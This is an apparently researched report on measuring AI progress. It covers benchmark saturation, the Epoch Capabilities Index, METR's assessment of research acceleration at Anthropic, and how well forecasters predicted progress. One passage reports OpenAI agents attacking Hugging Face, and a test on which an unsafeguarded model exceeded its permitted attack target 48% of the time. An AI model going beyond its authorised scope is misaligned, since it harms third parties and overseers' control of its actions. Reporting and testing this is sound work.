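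Experts can score judgment tests well only while models are no better than the experts, so even a larger TASTE would be useful for a limited time. If people agree with the experts' labels only 77% of the time, some of the labels are probably matters of opinion, or wrong. A model that scored 85% might have better judgment than most people, or might just be better at predicting what these experts prefer. To tell the difference, someone would have to carry out both proposals in many pairs and compare the results, which could take months or years.

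Expert scoring also costs far more than running a program, and scorers can disagree or let their view of AI affect their marks. Assessors can reduce this bias by mixing human and AI work and hiding which is which. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

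The present gap matters less if it is closing quickly. Todd argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, because verifiability is a matter of degree and skills carry over between kinds of task. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

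Todd is right that a low score does not imply slow progress. Opus 5.5's evaluation designs support him, but the TASTE results do not yet, and neither test has enough data to establish how fast models are improving. METR could learn more by giving a larger set of judgment tasks to several generations of models and having the same people score all the work without knowing which model produced it.

### Unsolved problems

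Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematical questions that nobody has answered, so it has no answer key that could leak or contain errors. Its designers need problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. The Jacobian conjecture was such a problem, because its counterexample is easy to check. Long written proofs are harder to use in a test because specialists may need months to check one, unless the model also writes it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

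A list published in advance also lets everyone see which problems models fail to solve, which companies' announcements seldom do.

The main drawback is that each problem gives so little information. A model either solves it or does not, and a nearly complete argument usually earns no credit. A model with a 14% chance of solving each of 20 problems would still fail them all about one time in 20, so a score of zero cannot distinguish a model with no chance from one that is close to its first success. Models could therefore improve a great deal while still scoring zero.

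Nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is. The number of years it has been open is a poor guide, because hundreds of mathematicians may have tried one problem and only a handful another. Since no one has solved it, it has no human completion time to plot on METR's chart. If a model solves three problems on the list and its successor solves those and three more, the additional three could be much harder or much easier than the first three.

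Once a problem's solution is public, assessors can still give the problem to older models whose training ended before publication, provided the models have no web access. Assessors can then learn whether an earlier model could have solved the problem with more computing or better tools. They can also use these tests, to a limited extent, to connect new results to old ones.

Mathematicians can supply more open problems, but OpenAI's large batch of results in October suggests that models may now solve them quickly. If a list is chosen because its problems are easy to check, models are likely to solve the easier ones soon and may then solve none of the rest for a long time.

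### Fresh versions of old tests

Assessors can also keep a test's format and change its contents, as school mathematics contests do every year. Many AI benchmarks now have version numbers. For example, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, OSWorld 2.0 and version 2 of FrontierMath's hardest tier. A new version is not necessarily harder, because designers also release new versions to fix faulty tasks or replace leaked ones.

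New test items work well against contamination, at least at first, and can still be scored automatically. They help less with saturation unless they are also harder, and even harder items can saturate quickly. Models came close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-2 within 18 months of its release, and on ARC-AGI-3 within six, though only in the more generous set-up.

OpenAI also built a test in response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Because Astra's score is already perfect, the test cannot show whether a later model is any better.

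Assessors can link scores on two versions of a test by giving both versions to the same models. Suppose model A scores 90% on the old version and 50% on the new one, and a later model B scores 90% on the new one. Without A's score on the new version, assessors would see 90% for both models and might conclude that there had been no progress.

The logistic formula used for time horizons can put both results on one scale. In its simplest form, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is σ(ability − difficulty). A's scores of 90% on the old version and 50% on the new one correspond to σ(2.2) and σ(0), so the new version is 2.2 units harder. B scores 90% on the new version, so it is 2.2 units more able than A. On the old version, B would score σ(4.4), or about 98.8%. That is only 8.8 points more than A, compared with a 40-point difference on the new version.

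This calculation treats all the questions in a version as equally difficult, though item response theory can correct for that. It also assumes that both versions test the same skill, and no formula can guarantee that they do. If the new version requires much more reading, for example, a model that handles long documents well will seem to have improved sharply in general ability.

Retesting old models costs money, and developers sometimes withdraw them. When METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, it did not retest its oldest models, so it could not directly compare the growth rates from the two suites over the whole period since 2019. Designers who expect to replace a test could avoid this problem by running several current models on the new version before models outgrow the old one.

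Testers can also learn more from existing tasks by measuring the time or effort a model needs. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%. That gap is modest, but in OpenAI's simulations Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. Speed can still distinguish models after their scores reach the ceiling. But it depends partly on the hardware and software around the model, so a faster result is not always evidence of a more capable model.

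### Learning from experience

In most benchmarks, a model starts each task with no memory of the others. But an employee who could not remember yesterday's mistakes would be of limited use, however well they did on their first day. Tests of learning from experience therefore repeat an activity and try to measure whether the model improves.

Epoch AI's EBR-bench uses Earthborne Rangers, the board game at which models had improved little with repeated play as of July. The game's rules determine how well a player did, so scoring doesn't require expert opinion. The game also involves many interacting decisions, which leaves models plenty to learn after their first attempt.

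A test like this needs many games, because luck affects each result. Suppose scores typically vary by 10 points from game to game, and a tester compares ten first games with ten fifth games. The standard error of the difference is then about 4.5 points. The average would have to rise by about 9 points before the tester could rule out chance by the usual standard, so the test could miss slow learning.

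The result also depends on what information the model can keep between games. A model that keeps only short notes may lose most of what it worked out, and one that keeps a complete record may have trouble finding the useful parts. A flat result on EBR-bench could therefore reflect the software around a model as well as the model itself, as with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

Prior knowledge can skew the comparison the other way. A model that has read strategy guides for the game in training will play its first game well and have less left to learn. It may then show a smaller gain than a weaker model that started with no knowledge of the game. Testers should report the first score along with the improvement, and using a newly invented game would reduce the effect of prior knowledge.

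Results from EBR-bench cannot be placed directly on an older trend line, because older benchmarks measured how well models did on separate tasks and this one measures how much a score changes. Testers could start a new trend by running older models on the same game, if those models can play it well enough to finish. The test could remain useful for a long time if models continue to learn little from repeated play. But a new method of giving models lasting memory could raise scores suddenly, with little warning from earlier results.

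## Is progress speeding up, and how would one tell?

Progress on hard tests roughly doubled in speed in 2024, as measured by the broadest public index. It may have sped up again at Anthropic since late 2025, but this is less certain. METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI now does part of the research. However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and people disagree about how to interpret the rest.

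No single test stays useful long enough to show whether progress is speeding up, so assessors need a scale that spans many generations of models. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are two such scales.

### How the index joins many tests

Epoch AI builds the ECI with item response theory, the method Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. The index treats each benchmark as an item and predicts a model's score *P* on it:

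P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. For example, suppose two models have abilities of 1 and 2, and two tests each have *a* = 1.

| | Easy test (*b* = −2) | Hard test (*b* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 1 | 95% | 38% |
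| Model with ability 2 | 98% | 62% |

The same difference in ability produces a gap of 3 percentage points on the easy test and 24 on the hard one. If the hard test had a discrimination of 2, the scores would be 27% and 73%. In practice, Epoch AI knows only the scores and uses a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce them.

Assessors can compare models without running them all on the same benchmarks. Models that were run on both older and newer benchmarks link the two, just as they link two versions of one benchmark. Dozens of benchmarks provide many such links, so one faulty benchmark distorts the comparison less.

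The scores are very uncertain where links are few. The standard index leaves out models that were released before 2023 or have fewer than four benchmark scores. Epoch AI relaxed those rules for one study of the longer trend, and the 90% interval for OPT-1.3B, a small 2022 model, ran from 10 to 119. Intervals for recent leading models usually extend about three points either way.

The formula does not determine the scale's units. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the difference between them matters, and so does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which sets the scale for all other scores. The scale has no natural zero, so GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores also change slightly when new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro scored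 154.0 in the data for the longer trend and 153.1 in September 2026.

### Are the steps equal?

A rise from 120 to 130 may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 150 to 160. Someone could stretch the upper half of the scale, adjust the S-shaped curve to match, and fit every score equally well. A straight line on the original scale would bend upwards on the stretched one, so an apparent acceleration could come from the choice of scale.

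In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026) raises the related worry that benchmark designers and model developers might both push the index towards a straight line, whatever the underlying progress looks like. Designers write new tests in response to what models can already do, and developers train models with benchmarks in mind.

One reply is that a step has a fixed meaning within the formula. On a test with *a* = 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whether the test is easy or hard. This makes the scale consistent but doesn't show that the odds of success are the right measure of ability.

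Comparing when different developers' models sped up is a better way to check whether a distortion in the scale caused the bend in the trend line. If it did, every developer's line would bend at the same score. OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, at a score of about 136. Anthropic's passed that score without an obvious bend and showed no clear change until about a year later, in late 2025, at about 147. METR's time horizon, which is based on human working time, also sped up in 2024. A distorted scale is therefore a poor explanation for the 2024 change, though it could still affect estimates of how large the change was.

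### Testing for a change of pace

A curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, even if the extra bends are noise. A fairer test is whether the curve predicts results that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight curves this way. In the table, *y* is the score, *t* is time, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data, unrelated to those in the item response formula.

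| Curve | Form | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible step between them |
| Line with at most one bend | Straight segments | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises ever more gently |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
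| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises at a rate set by *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

The researchers fitted all eight curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning code. For the ECI, they began with data up to June 2024, fitted each curve, and measured how far its predictions were from the later results. Then they added one more result and repeated the process. Before comparing the curves, they had chosen errors over the following six months as the main yardstick.

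The number of releases can distort such a test. If companies release small updates more often, a chart of releases can look steeper even when the best available model improves at the same pace. The researchers therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one in which they drew a line between successive records and read off a value for every day. Their main conclusions held in all four.

Three of the measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so it is unclear from the study whether the pace is still rising or rose once and then held steady, which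 makes a large difference to forecasts.

The split also benefits from hindsight that the other curves lack, since nobody in early 2024 would have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models. And the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within a few months of one another, including more reinforcement learning and more computing at answer time.

Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and developers have not focused on this set-up in training. The lack of acceleration would make sense if the speed-up on other measures came from reinforcement learning on other kinds of task. However, the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too short to detect anything but a large change. The three measures that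 did speed up consist largely of mathematics and programming tasks, where computers can check the answers, so they are not independent of one another and may be a poor guide to progress on other work.

### Eight to 15 points a year, or six to 14?

Epoch AI has published two sets of growth rates for the best ECI score. They differ mostly because Epoch drew the trend lines differently for each set.

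| | Analysis of data to December 2025 | Analysis of data to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | From December 2021 | From GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Shape | One line with a single bend | Two separate lines, for reasoning models and the rest |
| Slower rate | 8.3 points a year | 6.4 points a year |
| Faster rate | 15.5 points a year | 14.2 points a year |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 2.2 times |

The slower rate comes from starting at GPT-4, which leaves out the preceding 15 months, when the best score rose from about 109 to 126, but keeps the following year, when it rose by less than one point. The longer analysis includes both periods. Scores from before 2023 are uncertain, but Epoch AI found that leaving them out did not substantially change its conclusions.

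The faster rate differs because of how the jump is handled. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the reasoning line in the newer analysis was already 4.7 points above the other line, equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. Epoch AI leaves this jump as a gap between its two lines, whereas a joined line has to climb more steeply to include it.

That probably also explains why the joined line bends on 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Even the 90% interval for the bend ends in August, before the release. The line seems to start climbing early because it is fitted to the higher scores that come later.

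The uncertainty intervals are wide enough to include both sets of rates. In the older analysis, the slower rate is between 6 and 11 points a year, the faster one is between 13 and 18, and the speed-up is between 1.3 and 3.1 times. In 2,000 random resamplings of the record-setting models, the bent line scored better than a straight one 90% of the time on one standard criterion and about 80% on another, even though both criteria penalise extra adjustable numbers. The evidence for a change of pace in 2024 is therefore good, but the data don't support a more precise estimate of the speed-up than "about double".

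### METR's assessment of Anthropic

It is harder to judge from public scores whether progress sped up again, because the newest models are still inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to one of these companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

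METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are gaining ability on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers statistical noise under one way of analysing the data. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

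The figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. By contrast, the LessWrong analysis *Over eight months of progress in two* had suggested that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks and so get higher scores than Epoch AI's independent tests would give. These effects would bias the result in different ways, and outsiders cannot test for them without the internal scores. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

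METR gives several reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong. The acceleration could be larger if Anthropic is closer to automating research than the evidence suggests, or smaller if the earlier rate was unusually slow, since a return to the usual rate would then look like a speed-up.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up rival developers. METR could still disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. In a table, METR lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the evidence it saw but could not describe. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations even when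 seen in full.

Other features of the arrangement affect how much weight the result deserves. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

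The estimate is still worth taking seriously, because METR drew its own conclusions and published the awkward details. But a reader who has only the public evidence should use a wider range than METR does, and the 1.1 to 2.9 from its alternative analyses is a sensible starting point.

### How much of it is AI's doing?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before and the causes add up, AI contributes 0.8 times the old rate, and the models would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. If the true speed-up is only 1.3 times, the same share is 0.24 times the old rate. METR thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

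METR also found that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training; researchers described only "signs of life". The claim is therefore that AI makes human researchers much more productive.

How much more? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted material. The argument has four steps:

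1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute keeps growing as before, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total. If methods had supplied two thirds of past progress, they have to arrive 2.5 times as fast.
2. AI may not be responsible for the whole speed-up, so Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
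3. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, output rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour.
4. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After months of faster progress, the required gain may be about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated gain. This is weak support, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and Cotra's answer depends on the equal weighting in step 3. If experiments are limited mainly by computing, even a tenfold gain in labour would not double the pace. The arithmetic is more useful for ruling AI out as the main reason for a doubled pace. It would do so if independent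 evidence showed that AI only doubles what researchers get done.

OpenAI's figures offer a rough comparison. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so AI should be speeding up OpenAI's research by a similar amount. OpenAI's report shows researchers using about ten times as many tokens as in July and a steep rise in lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. That counts somewhat against METR's conclusion but does not refute it, because a fixed supply of computing power would limit the number of experiments even if AI helped researchers choose and design them better.

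### One jump or a steeper slope?

Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, scored far above the company's earlier models. This may have been a single jump, with progress at the same pace before and after it.

A larger model could produce such a jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier, bigger than Anthropic's Opus models. Its speculative estimate is that training took about 10²⁷ operations, which is close to the long-run industry trend but may be above Anthropic's own. If so, progress could slow again with later models. A comment on the post says that Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, continued the earlier Opus line.

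Epoch AI's public scores for Anthropic's models show how much the estimated rate of progress depends on a single release. Each rate below is the slope of a straight line between the first and last models in that period.

| From | To | Points a year | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 12.9 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 16.4 | 1.3 times |
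| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 22.4 | 1.7 times |

Fable 5, the public release in the Mythos class, came out 12 days after Opus 4.8. Including it in the trend turns a slight acceleration into a large one. The public record therefore fits a sudden jump and few other patterns.

It takes time to tell a one-time jump from a faster pace of improvement. Suppose scores had been rising 15 points a year, and a model released six months after the supposed change scores 7 points above the old trend line. A single jump of 7 points would explain that score, and so would a new pace of 29 points a year. Three months after that model's release, the scores expected under the two explanations differ by only 3.5 points, about the uncertainty in one model's score. Six months after its release, they differ by 7 points.

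METR's data run to October and include several unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change, but says the unreleased models rule that out. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

If METR dated older models by their public release and unreleased ones by when they first existed inside the company, the trend line would steepen at the end even if the pace of progress were constant. At 29 points a year, dating a model two months earlier puts it nearly 5 points above the trend. The comparison is fair only if METR dated old and new models in the same way.

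dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a mixture fits well: a jump at Mythos, then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow for the time researchers need to put a better model to use, makes it 1.69 times. dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double.

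The Opus models have since been catching up. Taken alone, they improve by nearly 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line, and would soon draw level if both rates continued. dprkay suggests that Anthropic now trains Opus models partly on the output of Mythos, which would give them a temporary boost. A straight line fitted to all the models combines this catch-up with progress at the frontier.

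METR is confident that compute was not the cause, which is hard to reconcile with a jump that came from a bigger model. dprkay suggests that METR may have meant only that compute did not start doubling faster, or that Mythos may have been on the compute trend all along, with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 below it. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the training compute of each model.

A jump with no change in slope looks unlikely, since METR rejected that explanation after seeing the later models. A jump plus a speed-up by a factor of about 1.6 fits the chart about as well as METR's factor of 1.9, and there are too few models to tell which is right.

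### The same speed-up, arriving late?

The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for the steeper slope in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Responding to METR's report, nostalgebraist separated the ECI by developer and found that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. OpenAI's models led the field at the time, so its trend line was nearly the same as the industry's. Anthropic's line steepened later, in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. Each company therefore sped up once, and the pace of the frontier as a whole did not double twice.

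nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's bend should need a new explanation. It may be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI. Nobody credited the 2024 change to AI agents helping with research, because the agents of the time were not good enough.

Epoch AI's data support the description. All four models that set new ECI records in 2026 fall within two points of a straight line that begins in September 2024, and no model released between Claude Fable 5 and mid-August beat its record. METR's own capability index also shows no sudden change of pace in early 2026. At least until the summer, the pace of progress at the public frontier had not changed a second time, and Anthropic had gone from trailing the frontier to leading it.

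A total can also grow faster when none of its parts speeds up, because the fastest-growing part becomes a larger share of it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds this in the revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

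The late-arrival account works better as a description than as an explanation. Similar bends in a curve can have different causes, and METR saw evidence about Anthropic's methods that nostalgebraist could not see. METR accepts that factors other than AI helped start the acceleration but claims, in Cotra's summary, that AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the report preferred another explanation, but it appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

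The two explanations lead to different predictions. If reinforcement learning is responsible, Anthropic's line should continue at its new slope, as OpenAI's did, or flatten when there is no more computing power to shift into that kind of training. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already uses so much of the training budget that doubling its share again may be impossible. METR's November chart shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

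If AI research assistance is responsible, the slope should keep rising as the assistants improve, and other developers with comparable models should speed up too. A rise in the all-developer figure from 1.4 towards 2 over the next year would favour METR's account, while a fall towards 1, together with a straight line for Anthropic itself, would favour nostalgebraist's. The practical stakes are higher at Anthropic than elsewhere, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

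### Measuring surprise in months

Points on an index mean little to most people, so assessors sometimes measure a surprising result by how many months later the trend would have reached it. In a June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI concluded from the public evidence that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

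Dividing a model's distance above the trend line by the line's slope shows how far ahead of schedule it is. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the ECI when the trend line was at 161.9. At 14.2 points a year, that lead of about half a point puts it about two weeks ahead of the trend. If Mythos Preview had earned the same score in April, it would have been roughly two months ahead. By either estimate, the surprise was much smaller on this broad index than in exploiting software flaws.

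Whether progress is speeding up depends on whose earlier trend sets the expectation. *Over eight months of progress in two* compares Mythos with Anthropic's own earlier pace, and by that measure the model arrived more than six months early. Part of that lead was catching up, because Anthropic had been behind the industry's leaders on the ECI.

A model's lead in months also depends on the slope of the trend line, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the trend. Seven ECI points equal about six months of progress at the pace of reasoning models and about 13 months at the older pace. The lead also shrinks if assessors refit the line to include the surprising model.

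## Did forecasters expect progress this fast?

Most forecasters underestimated how fast models would improve on tests, especially in mathematics. People who followed AI closely made smaller errors. In the best-known scenario of fast progress, models improved more by the end of 2025 than they actually did. Among forecasts of AI's effects on the world, some have been too high and others too low.

### How to score a forecast

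The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 5% to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.05)², or about 0.90. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so anyone who averages above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

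Squaring the gap also rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. Stating 10% to sound more certain worsens the expected score to 0.25.

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. When the forecast is a number, such as a test score, half of the outcomes should land above the forecaster's medians and about 60% between the 20th and 80th percentiles. Checking calibration takes many questions, and the outcomes of AI questions are often linked. Four independent events with a 10% chance each would all happen one time in 10,000. If all four depend on the same advance, such as the arrival of reasoning models, they could all happen one time in ten. Wrong forecasts on four AI benchmarks in one year may therefore all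 come from a single mistake.

### The forecasts of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI models would reach on several tests by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score was then about 7%. The median forecast was 12.7% and the outcome was 50.3%, so models gained more than seven times as many points as expected. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, the forecast was 57.1% and the outcome was 67.5%. However, the forecasters expected slightly more progress than occurred on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

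In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament on long-term risks to humanity, whose participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Participants forecast when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median forecast was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts, but AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by the end of 2025 and experts 8.6%, which resulted in Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 respectively.

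The experts did better on that question, but not across the tournament as a whole. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so their error on AI did not simply reflect a general tendency to underestimate technological progress.

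### The AI 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, the AI newsletter publisher AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. The 421 respondents were an unusual group. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The last column of the table shows the actual gain divided by the predicted gain, so a figure above 1 means models improved more than expected.

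| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
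| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

These forecasts are much closer than those of 2021, but some of the ratios make them look more accurate than they were. OpenAI announced o3 around the time the survey opened, raising the best score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% and on FrontierMath to 24%. Measured from o3's score, the gain on SWE-bench Verified was a little over half what respondents expected. The RE-Bench outcome comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which ran on only five of the seven tasks. Stronger models might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

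The respondents' written reasons help explain why their Cybench forecasts were so far off. Many did not extrapolate from earlier results, and some thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks. But on SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected the companies to train their models hard for a benchmark whose scores they liked to advertise. Epoch AI thinks that argument was broadly right and is slightly puzzled that scores did not get closer to 90%.

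Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI's risk ratings for its models would rise. The median forecast was a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three linked questions are weak evidence of the respondents' skill.

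Their largest error was underestimating AI companies' revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion. They also overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

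### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy roughly every month. The panel began with 339 experts and also includes superforecasters and members of the public. The experts are a broader group than AI Digest's readers and generally expect slower change.

In August and September 2025 the institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. About 14 months after the survey closed, AI had solved or substantially helped to solve two of them, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. One domain expert had written that current AI did not seem able to do such creative work at all. An expert also cited the June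 2025 view of the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI was still very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

If the 2027 question resolves as yes, the experts' 10% forecast will have a squared error of 0.81. However, some of the low forecasts partly reflected the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Many respondents thought this made the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do. A forecaster who read the question that way could have been right to answer 10% while expecting a proof within a year. Respondents also disagreed about how much help would count as substantial.

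*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the newest published forecasts of METR's time horizon, from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

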